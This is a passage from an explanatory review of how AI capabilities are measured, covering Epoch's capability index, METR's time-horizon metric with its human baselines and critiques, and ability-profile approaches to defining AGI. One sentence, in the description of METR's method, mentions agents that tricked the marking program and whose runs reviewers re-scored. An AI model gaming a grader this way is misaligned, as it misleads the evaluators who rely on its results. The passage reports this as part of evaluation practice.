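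A single score describes results much less well when the comparison includes people. Most people find the ARC-AGI puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking can reproduce both. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, modelled each test-taker with four abilities instead of one. It included several groups of people, ranging from average humans to committees of experts, and two of the groups were at high-school level. The four axes that emerged were abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. The four-axis model predicted left-out scores far better than a single axis did.

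The improvement doesn't show that comparing AI models with each other requires four numbers, because the data also included people and the puzzles that people find easy. The four-axis results are also unstable. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and without extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything, repeated runs produced different axes. Even with the assumptions, four of ten runs placed the groups of people differently from the other six while fitting the scores equally well. In the six runs that agreed, the best models of August 2026 had probably passed average people on the abstract puzzles, but in the other four they hadn't.

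### Why scores rise together

A common factor in the scores need not be a common ability in the models. In a group of children aged four to sixteen, shoe size and vocabulary go together closely, because both increase with age. Likewise, newer models tend to have more computing power behind them, better training data and better training methods. If all of these improve everything a little, then scores on unrelated benchmarks will rise together even if the abilities behind them have nothing to do with each other. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates grow in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, which fits this explanation well. (It fits the idea of one underlying ability just as well, if compute is what increases that ability.)

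Epoch AI's study of principal components describes two possibilities, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, there is a single ability, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In the contingent case, there are many separate abilities that each need their own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo could beat any human at Go but do nothing else, whereas early language models, trained only to predict text from the web, overtook specialised programs on one language task after another.

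Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. The Claude pattern is some evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Release dates don't explain this pattern, since both ends of that component include older and newer models. But the effect is small compared with the general one, and Epoch calls it weak evidence. Epoch gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on training data for particular industries, which would make little sense if general ability were enough.

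If models improve at mathematics, coding and science together, a single number summarises their performance accurately on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, whether the cause is one underlying ability or a developer working on all three. The cause matters for tasks that no developer has worked on. If scores rise together only because developers work on every area, a high general score is no reason to expect success on those tasks. Epoch suggests finding an unusual benchmark that models can't have trained on and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which benchmarks count as unusual.

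### What goes into the index

The score also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested this by refitting their statistical model a hundred times, each time dropping some of the benchmarks at random. In their main analysis, the best AI models gained 0.55 units of capability a year. Across the random selections, the median estimate was 0.54, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

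This is reassuring about any one benchmark, but not about the whole collection. The authors suspect that the collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and if it does, random selections from it will usually lean the same way. The weights are also partly arbitrary. Each benchmark counts as one item however many questions it contains, so splitting a benchmark in half would roughly double its influence without adding any information.

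Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows how much the choice of benchmarks can matter for a given model by recalculating the score from only the benchmarks in one field. A model might score 160 in mathematics and 155 in general, which means it does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general score of 160. The field-specific scores can't show whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at programming, because the method scales each one to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Epoch AI notes in its FAQ that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very good in its own field.

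Developers can also train for the tests or report only the flattering results. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading labs had publicly reported with benchmarks they had not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, a difference that equals less than three months of progress at the usual rate and could easily be due to chance. This is decent evidence against large-scale distortion, though 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate amount. A benchmark may also behave differently for old and new models, as *The Price of Intelligence* found. The formula cannot represent this because it gives each benchmark a single difficulty and a single slope for all models.

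### Lewis's argument about units

People also want to use the index to say how fast AI is improving and whether the pace is picking up, which requires more than ranking the models correctly. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that neither the ECI nor any other current measure can support claims about the pace of progress. An earlier post, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, objected to plotting benchmark scores over time and looking for speed-ups, and Lewis extends the objection to indexes and time horizons.

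A claim about speed needs an interval scale, where one extra unit always stands for the same amount. On the Celsius scale, for example, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Exam marks don't work this way. A student with 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than one with 4 out of 10, but we wouldn't conclude that the first is 50% better. Lewis sees two gaps, one between the measurement and the thing measured, and another between the thing measured and what people care about. A ranking can tolerate some looseness at both gaps, but equal units require an almost perfect fit at each.

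The spacing between models in the ECI comes from the S-shaped curve that the researchers chose. With a slope of 1, the curve puts a model that scores 27% one unit below one that scores 50%, and a model that scores 88% two units above it. The upper gap is twice the lower one, whereas with a straight line it would be about 1.65 times as large. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted their data just as well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the curve.

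Lewis thinks the choice between those two shapes matters little, since the overall picture would look much the same with either. The assumption that every benchmark follows the *same* shape matters more. It is hard to see why score should relate to capability in the same way for chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks. If each benchmark can have its own rising curve, the data determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

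Even when the formula is correct, it gives little basis for interpreting distances between capability scores. If we replace each capability C with K = e^C and each difficulty D with E = e^D, the formula becomes K^a/(K^a + E^a) and predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. But linear growth of 0.55 units a year in C becomes exponential growth of about 73% a year in K. No benchmark result could favour one version over the other. This is why progress can look steady on a chart of the ECI and explosive on a chart of time horizons, although Lewis regards the two charts as essentially the same picture with different vertical axes.

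Units of capability can't be defined by the odds of success, because benchmarks' slopes differ too much. One ECI point raises the odds of a correct answer by about 8% on WeirdML and 23% on ARC-AGI. If all benchmarks had the same slope, each extra unit would multiply the odds by the same factor on every one of them, much as a fixed lead in chess ratings gives the same winning chances at every level. Lewis adds that even then, the units would be equal only as measures of success at benchmark questions. Doubling someone's odds of answering mathematics questions correctly does not make them twice as good at mathematics.

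In its published answers, Epoch AI describes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as a linear scale. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a change in slope is a sign of faster or slower progress. Epoch also warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. The one well-known test of impressiveness didn't match many people's impressions. In a version of the analysis that included older models, Ho and colleagues put the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.0, although many people had been more impressed by the earlier step. Ho and colleagues suggest that a string of releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step feel gradual, or that too little data made the GPT-3 estimate unreliable. Lewis thinks the sizes of the steps were products of the statistical model.

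Either explanation is possible, and public impressions are a poor measure of progress anyway. Lewis's argument still seems right about the general claim that AI progress "is linear" or "is exponential", because the answer changes with a relabelling that no data can rule out. But the order of the models doesn't depend on the units, and Lewis accepts that people can often tell a very large gap from a small one. Using the index to predict when models will reach 80% on a particular benchmark also gives the same date in C and in K.

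### Which measures sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures for signs that progress had sped up. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. They fitted each curve to the data before a cut-off date, scored how well it predicted the next six months, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the test.

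| Measure | What it covers | Did it speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Broad mix of benchmarks | Yes |
| METR 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Mainly software tasks, by length | Yes |
| Combined mathematics index | Several mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Coding with five attempts and no outside tools | No |

For the three that sped up, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which appeared in 2024 and write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other upward-bending curves fit nearly as well, so the study doesn't establish an exact rate. For WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit best throughout.

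The three positive results are not fully independent, since FrontierMath, for example, counts toward both the ECI and the mathematics index. All three also draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and where developers have concentrated their training. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without these advantages. The WeirdML result fits that warning, since few developers train models to write code in five attempts without tools. But WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change of pace.

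Lewis offers another explanation, which is that the mix of benchmarks changed. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024, and many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. On Lewis's estimate, the slopes of benchmarks released since then are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. If the general factor gradually turned into a measure of reasoning, reasoning models would seem to pull ahead faster than they really did. METR's measure similarly switches from a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, and its trend steepens at about that point. WeirdML, a single benchmark with no such switch, shows no change in trend.

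The general argument about units isn't enough to explain away a sudden bend. A smooth relabelling of the scale, like the one from C to K, stretches the values just before and just after the bend by nearly the same factor, so the bend remains. Epoch measures its slopes over a year or more on each side, however, so a relabelling could still change their ratio. A sharp bend would disappear only if the scale itself changed abruptly at the same moment. Lewis offers evidence that it did but calls the case far from conclusive. The new benchmarks may be better at telling models apart, in which case the formula has already allowed for their steeper slopes. Old benchmarks may also look shallow only because most models in the data now score near the maximum on them.

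The dates are inconclusive. Ho and colleagues had found a break in their own series in April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units, several months before reasoning models became common. With so few leading models, an error of a few months would be unsurprising. Their method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. Lewis did not refit the index on only the older or only the newer benchmarks, reasoning that the smaller amount of data would probably hide any change of pace.

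## Measuring capability by how long a task takes a person

METR's time horizon measures AI capability by how long tasks take people. Almost everyone knows roughly what an afternoon's work is, whereas an ECI score of 150 means little outside the index. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed the metric in response to a puzzle. Capabilities were clearly rising fast in some sense, yet models couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's. METR's explanation was that agents struggle more with stringing many steps together than with the knowledge or skill needed for a single step. If so, agents should fail more often at longer tasks, and METR did find that the time a task takes an expert strongly predicts whether a model succeeds at it.

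The idea of tying an ability score to an outside scale predates time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, mention the Lexile Framework, which does this for reading. They also point out that a time horizon needs tasks that somebody has timed, whereas the ECI can include almost any benchmark because it needs no outside scale.

### From timed people to a horizon

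METR starts with a set of tasks, 228 in the version it used for most of 2026. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. Typical tasks are looking up a fact, writing a function or training a classifier. A program marks each result as a pass or fail.

METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them, giving them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents. About four people attempt a typical task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR had no usable human time for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it relied on an expert's figure instead.

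Next, the agent attempts each task about six times, within limits on time and on the amount of text it may process. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent tricked the marking program, and re-score them. METR then fits a curve to the agent's results:

chance of success = σ(b(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula again, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. A base-2 logarithm counts doublings, so the formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. (METR writes it with natural logarithms, which changes the value of b and nothing else.)

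Suppose h is 120 minutes and b is 0.6. On a task that takes a person 120 minutes, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. A one-hour task is one doubling shorter, which gives σ(0.6), or about 65%. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, which gives σ(−1.2), or about 23%.

The logistic function reaches 0.8 at about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter than two hours, which is 120/2^2.31, or about 24 minutes. A 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. Estimating it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate, which helps explain why METR doesn't publish one.

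The 80% figure depends heavily on the slope. If b were 1.2 instead of 0.6, the same two-hour model would have an 80% horizon of about 54 minutes. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its top and bottom can't be fitted separately. METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note on the metric's limitations that a model that gets better at very long tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon, because its curve becomes flatter.

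Failures on easy tasks also distort the curve. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened its curve, which lengthened the 50% horizon.

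Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where each equal step up multiplies the horizon by the same factor. A straight line means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't force the points into a line.

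### What a two-hour horizon means

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) cites MIT Technology Review's point that people often misread METR's plot. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and one mistake is to read it as the time an agent can work on its own.

The 50% is an average across tasks of a given length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

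Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, the attempts all succeeded or all failed. About 60% would have done so if the attempts were independent and had the chance of success fitted to each task's length. The time a task takes a person therefore leaves out much of what makes it easy or hard for a particular model.

### How the task set moves the number

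In January 2026 METR moved from version 1.0 of its task set to version 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the old instructions were confusing or the marking program had errors. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives new estimates for 14 models, including these:

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change | Confidence interval, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
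| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 170–729 |

The models hadn't changed. METR also switched to different software for running the tests, but a separate comparison showed that this had a fairly small effect. Most of the change in the estimated horizons came from the choice of tasks and random variation between runs. For example, OpenAI seemed to have improved GPT-4's horizon by more than half between March and November 2023 in version 1.0, but version 1.1 shows no such improvement.

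Because estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the trend became steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers version 1.1 the better set, which seems fair given the repairs. Still, the revision changed the estimated pace by as much as many changes that people would report as news about AI.

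Long tasks are the scarcest. In 2025 the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, and *how to game the metr plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks fell within that range. The topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, perhaps without intending to. One reply was that the evidence for exponential growth also includes the preceding six years and similar trends in other data sets. This is a good defence of the trend, but it does little to support the estimated horizon of any one model.

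Version 1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, but METR had human times for only five of them. There soon proved to be too few long tasks to measure Claude Opus 4.6 precisely. Its estimate of about 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that the set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. To locate the point where a model starts to fail, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that point, and the set had hardly any longer ones. This is also why the interval extends much further above the estimate than below it, a criticism *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* made at the time.

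A few tasks can change a model's estimated time horizon by hours. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. The drop came almost entirely from five machine-learning research tasks. On one of them, the previous version of Claude had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR regards the scores as legitimate.

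METR also tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the curve. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The resulting estimates mostly fall within the published intervals, which are very wide. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described version 1.1 of the task set as "nearly saturated". Hours of human work have no upper limit, but the longest tasks in this set took about 30 hours, so it approached saturation as other benchmarks do. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

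### The November 2026 update

METR published its next set of results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task set includes work estimated to take people far longer than anything in the original set. It also includes more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgment, and models did worse on these.

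Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days). METR's Version 1.1 gave a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. The new figure falls between the two, so it doesn't indicate a further speed-up or a slowdown.

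The level also fits the earlier data. Doubling every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February gives about 46 hours for a leading model released in September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. This is a weak test, because the starting point could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

In January, Cotra, who works at METR, made a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of 2026, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was far too low, and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours if anyone could measure it. A work week of about 40 hours falls between her two guesses, although both comparisons are rough because the task set changed.

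The new results rely more on estimated human times, because having several engineers each spend weeks on a task is slow and expensive. METR had checked such estimates against measured times on older tasks and found 80% of them within a factor of four of the true length. If the same error applies to week-long tasks, one that METR estimates at 40 hours might take anywhere from 10 to 160. Errors in both directions partly cancel over many tasks, but the longest estimates are more likely to be too high, because selecting extreme values from noisy data also selects the largest errors. METR's rough correction for this in version 1.1 would have lowered the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

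Cotra also questions whether horizons of weeks or months mean the same thing as horizons of hours. Several people can't split up an hour of debugging, but they can split up a month-long software project, with one building the checkout page while another builds the inventory panel. Most very long projects may be made up of many tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could work through projects of any size, given good enough record-keeping.

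Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing six months of work cleanly might take two months. But agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler when their measured horizons were around 12 hours. Those jobs would take one person weeks or months, though they were unusually well specified. A colleague of Cotra's has suggested measuring the calendar time a large team would need, which would separate work that is intrinsically slow from work that is merely large.

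### Are the human times right?

Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the most sweeping criticism of the method, argues that the people who supplied the times were few and unrepresentative, and that paying them by the hour rewarded slow work. For HCAST, the collection that supplied most of the tasks longer than a minute, METR recruited engineers mainly through its employees' professional networks. Witkin estimates that each task had about three successful attempts. The engineers earned $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses for success and for being the fastest, but Witkin doubts that the bonuses outweighed the hourly rate for a typical participant.

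His best evidence comes from METR's own paper. METR timed its staff on real issues in its own code, and they were 5 to 18 times faster than the outside engineers it hired. A five-hour horizon for a newcomer might therefore be one hour or less for someone who knows the code. METR agrees that its times better represent a new hire or freelancer than an established employee. An employer who wants to know how much of an existing team's work an agent could do should expect a much shorter horizon than the published one.

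This matters more for the level of the horizons than for their trend. If every human time were five times too long, correcting them would divide every horizon by five, which would move the line on the logarithmic plot down without changing its slope. A factor of 5 is 2.3 doublings, and a factor of 18 is 4.2. At version 1.1's rate of 131 days per doubling, these corrections would delay the date at which models reach any given horizon by roughly 10 to 18 months. An error of that size is serious in a forecast for next year but modest in one for the next decade. METR argued similarly in its original paper that its forecast would hold even if the measurements were off by a factor of ten.

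Witkin replies that the errors probably aren't uniform. Very short tasks take about the same time whoever does them, but a specialist might finish a task rated as long far sooner than a generalist. More accurate times would then shorten the long tasks most, and progress would look slower. He adds that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact, and predicts that proper intervals for those times would be "enormous".

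A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), tested part of this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and the doubling time. The horizons' confidence intervals widened by only 14%, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, including one that accounted for people's failed attempts. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

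So Witkin was right that the levels are unreliable, but random error in the human times matters much less than he expected. His point about specialists is harder to settle because it involves a bias that grows with task length. ErnestScribbler raises another such bias but could not test it without more data from METR. If stronger engineers tended to get the harder tasks, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and real progress has been faster than the plot shows. Correcting for this would move the trend in the opposite direction from Witkin's correction.

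Witkin also worries that models had seen the answers. He estimates that about a third of the HCAST tasks in the first version had solutions online, and that about another third had public instructions. METR counts only 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in version 1.1 as having public statements and solutions. Leaving out the public tasks made little difference to the 50% horizon for most models, which is fairly good evidence that memorised answers aren't causing the trend.

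### Whether every doubling is the same step

METR's curve assumes that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step for an AI system as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated how difficult each task was for AI, mainly from which systems had solved it. They also replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve fitted to the data.

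Over most of the range, the curve was close to straight. Between about 2 and 30 minutes it was nearly flat, so a task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes a few minutes. The first of those two tenfold jumps is therefore much easier than the second. To check that the bend wasn't an accident of fitting, they repeatedly hid the results for about a fifth of the task families and then predicted them. The flexible curve did better than the straight one on all twelve accuracy measures, with the largest gains for systems whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes.

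Part of the explanation may be how people spend their time on short tasks. METR watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This makes a task longer without making it harder for a machine.

The flat stretch probably also explains why the GPT-4 estimates were so unstable. Both versions of GPT-4 had horizons in or near that stretch, where success barely depends on how long a task takes a person, so a small change in the results moves the 50% point a long way.

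The flat part also affects estimates of past progress. On version 1.1, the leading horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet about two years later. Three of the roughly four doublings in that period lie between 3.5 and 30 minutes, so much of the rise took less improvement than an equal rise elsewhere on the chart. This objection applies less to claims about progress since then, because newer models' horizons lie above the flat part.

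Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But when they plotted the systems' ability scores without converting them into minutes, the rescaled scores almost coincided with METR's horizons, and matched them better than the horizons from their own improved method did. METR's chart may thus mainly show general software ability, labelled in units of time, which fits Lewis's comparison of it with the ECI.

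The finding also makes extrapolation less certain. No task in version 1.1 took longer than about 30 hours, and there could be another flat or steep stretch beyond that. METR reports that an exponential curve fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. With the version 1.1 data, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable growth models that matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts.

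### Horizons for other kinds of work

In 2025 METR compared horizons across several domains, using data from other benchmarks. Growth was roughly exponential in those domains too, but the horizons differed greatly. Some critics had expected the exponential trend to be limited to software, and one reader who replied to Witkin cited this comparison as evidence against them. The result suggests that AI is improving quickly at many things, but it doesn't justify applying the software horizon to all of them.

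Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin lists the differences that METR had named: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt, and the environment mostly doesn't change until the agent acts. METR also rated its tasks of a minute or longer for "messiness", or how closely they resembled difficult real work in these and similar ways. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. But it comes from the March 2025 paper, so it includes no models released since, and it describes how well models performed at that time, not how fast they were improving.

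Researchers outside METR have applied its method to other tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used it on a well-known collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The paper compared METR's curve with one in which the chance of success decays exponentially as human time increases. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons. The paper still advises against treating a horizon as a fixed property of the model, because its results depended on the choice of human baseline, the family of puzzles and the mix of attempts available for each model.

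The method hardly works in some domains. METR found little connection between human time and AI success on tasks that involve understanding video, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similarly weak connection across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A curve fitted to such data still has a 50% point, but if models fail two-minute tasks about as often as two-hour ones, a rise in that point from two minutes to two hours needn't reflect much improvement. Nguyen and Fithian add that a single difficulty scale may still describe these tasks well if it isn't expressed in human time.

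## Profiles that score separate abilities

A general score and a time horizon each summarize a model's ability as a single number. Two models with the same number can still fail at different things, and people deciding what work to give a model mostly need to know what it will fail at. A capability profile can show this. Epoch AI's general factor accounts for only about half of the variation in benchmark scores, which leaves a lot of variation that a profile could help explain.

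*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares choosing an AI system with hiring a person. An employer can assume that applicants know a parcel still exists after somebody puts it in a cupboard, but can't assume the same of an AI system. Using school exams to test AI raises the same problem. The researchers also argue that a weaker system with predictable failures can be more useful than a stronger one that fails unpredictably, because people can check only the tasks it is likely to get wrong.

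### Ten equally weighted abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. They take their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies nearly all the major IQ tests. Psychologists developed it over a century by giving people many kinds of test and seeing which scores rose and fell together. The theory has the general factor *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100:

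| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities, in two cases because it could not process images or sound. GPT-5 scored zero only on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from experience. A typical test is whether the model can name somebody the user introduced yesterday. Memory retrieval didn't improve either. Both models could produce facts and ideas quickly, but they invented too many facts to earn any of the 4 points for accuracy.

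Planning counts for 1 point out of 100, which GPT-5 received. The sample question asks for a 14-day trip to three cities that fits the available flights and a friend's dates. It tests whether a model can find a workable sequence of actions when the question supplies all the facts and nothing changes before the model answers. A model could get full marks here and still lose the wholesaler's customers in SMB Bench by not filling their orders completely.

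The test is a list of task descriptions with examples, not a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Because the questions aren't fixed, it is harder for developers to train on them, but two careful graders may arrive at different totals. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every ability on the list, which is more than a college degree requires, so GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean it is a little over halfway to matching a typical graduate.

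Hendrycks and colleagues expect developers to hide the gaps with "capability contortions", such as giving a model a huge amount of text to work from so that it never has to remember anything between sessions, or letting it search for facts it can't reliably recall. They think these workarounds create an illusion of general ability and will fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Prunty and colleagues are more practical, and note that the software around a model can supply an ability the model lacks. The ARC-AGI-3 results support this view, at least for short games, since GPT-6 Astra did far better with the scaffold that preserved more of its earlier reasoning. A developer looking for weaknesses to fix needs a profile of the bare model, while a customer needs one of the whole system.

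### What the weights do to the total

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory storage gets 9 points for its speed, though a system that can't retain anything new is hard to call generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable and warn that a system with a total of 90% could still have crippling amnesia. They recommend reporting the profile along with the total.

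Because the ten abilities have equal weight, the way they are divided also affects the total. Three of them concern memory, where GPT-5 is weak. Counting memory as one ability and weighting the resulting eight equally would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 65% and GPT-4's from 27% to 29%. The measured progress between the two models would then be a fifth larger.

Another option is to keep the ten scores but penalise weak spots more heavily. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) does this with an exponent, p, on the grounds that a severe weakness in one ability usually impairs a person overall. With each ability scored from 0 to 1, the calculation is:

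total = (average of score^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. With p = 0.5, GPT-5's total falls to 49% and GPT-4's to 15%. As p approaches zero, both totals fall to zero, because each model has at least one score of zero. No experiment on the models can determine the right value of p, because choosing it requires a judgment about how much strength in one ability should make up for weakness in another.

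Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory provides some protection against bias, since psychologists didn't design it to make any AI system look good or bad. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this independence doesn't extend to later decisions about how to adapt the tests, weight the abilities and add up the results. The theory is also limited as a checklist for machines because it is based on differences between people. An ability that practically all adults share, such as knowing that hidden objects still exist, barely shows up in the data.

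### Measuring the height of the bar

Prunty and colleagues use a high jumper to explain a different approach. We can't predict an athlete's next jump just from knowing that she has cleared 85% of her attempts, because the bar may have been low. But if we know that she can clear two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three. A benchmark score is like the 85%. To get a measure that supports predictions, as the two-metre figure does, we need to know how difficult each question is.

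The ADeLe method ("annotated demand levels") supplies those heights. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, wrote 18 rubrics for rating a question's demands. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes these demands as what a fully competent solver needs in order to answer correctly. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning and knowing the limits of one's knowledge, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

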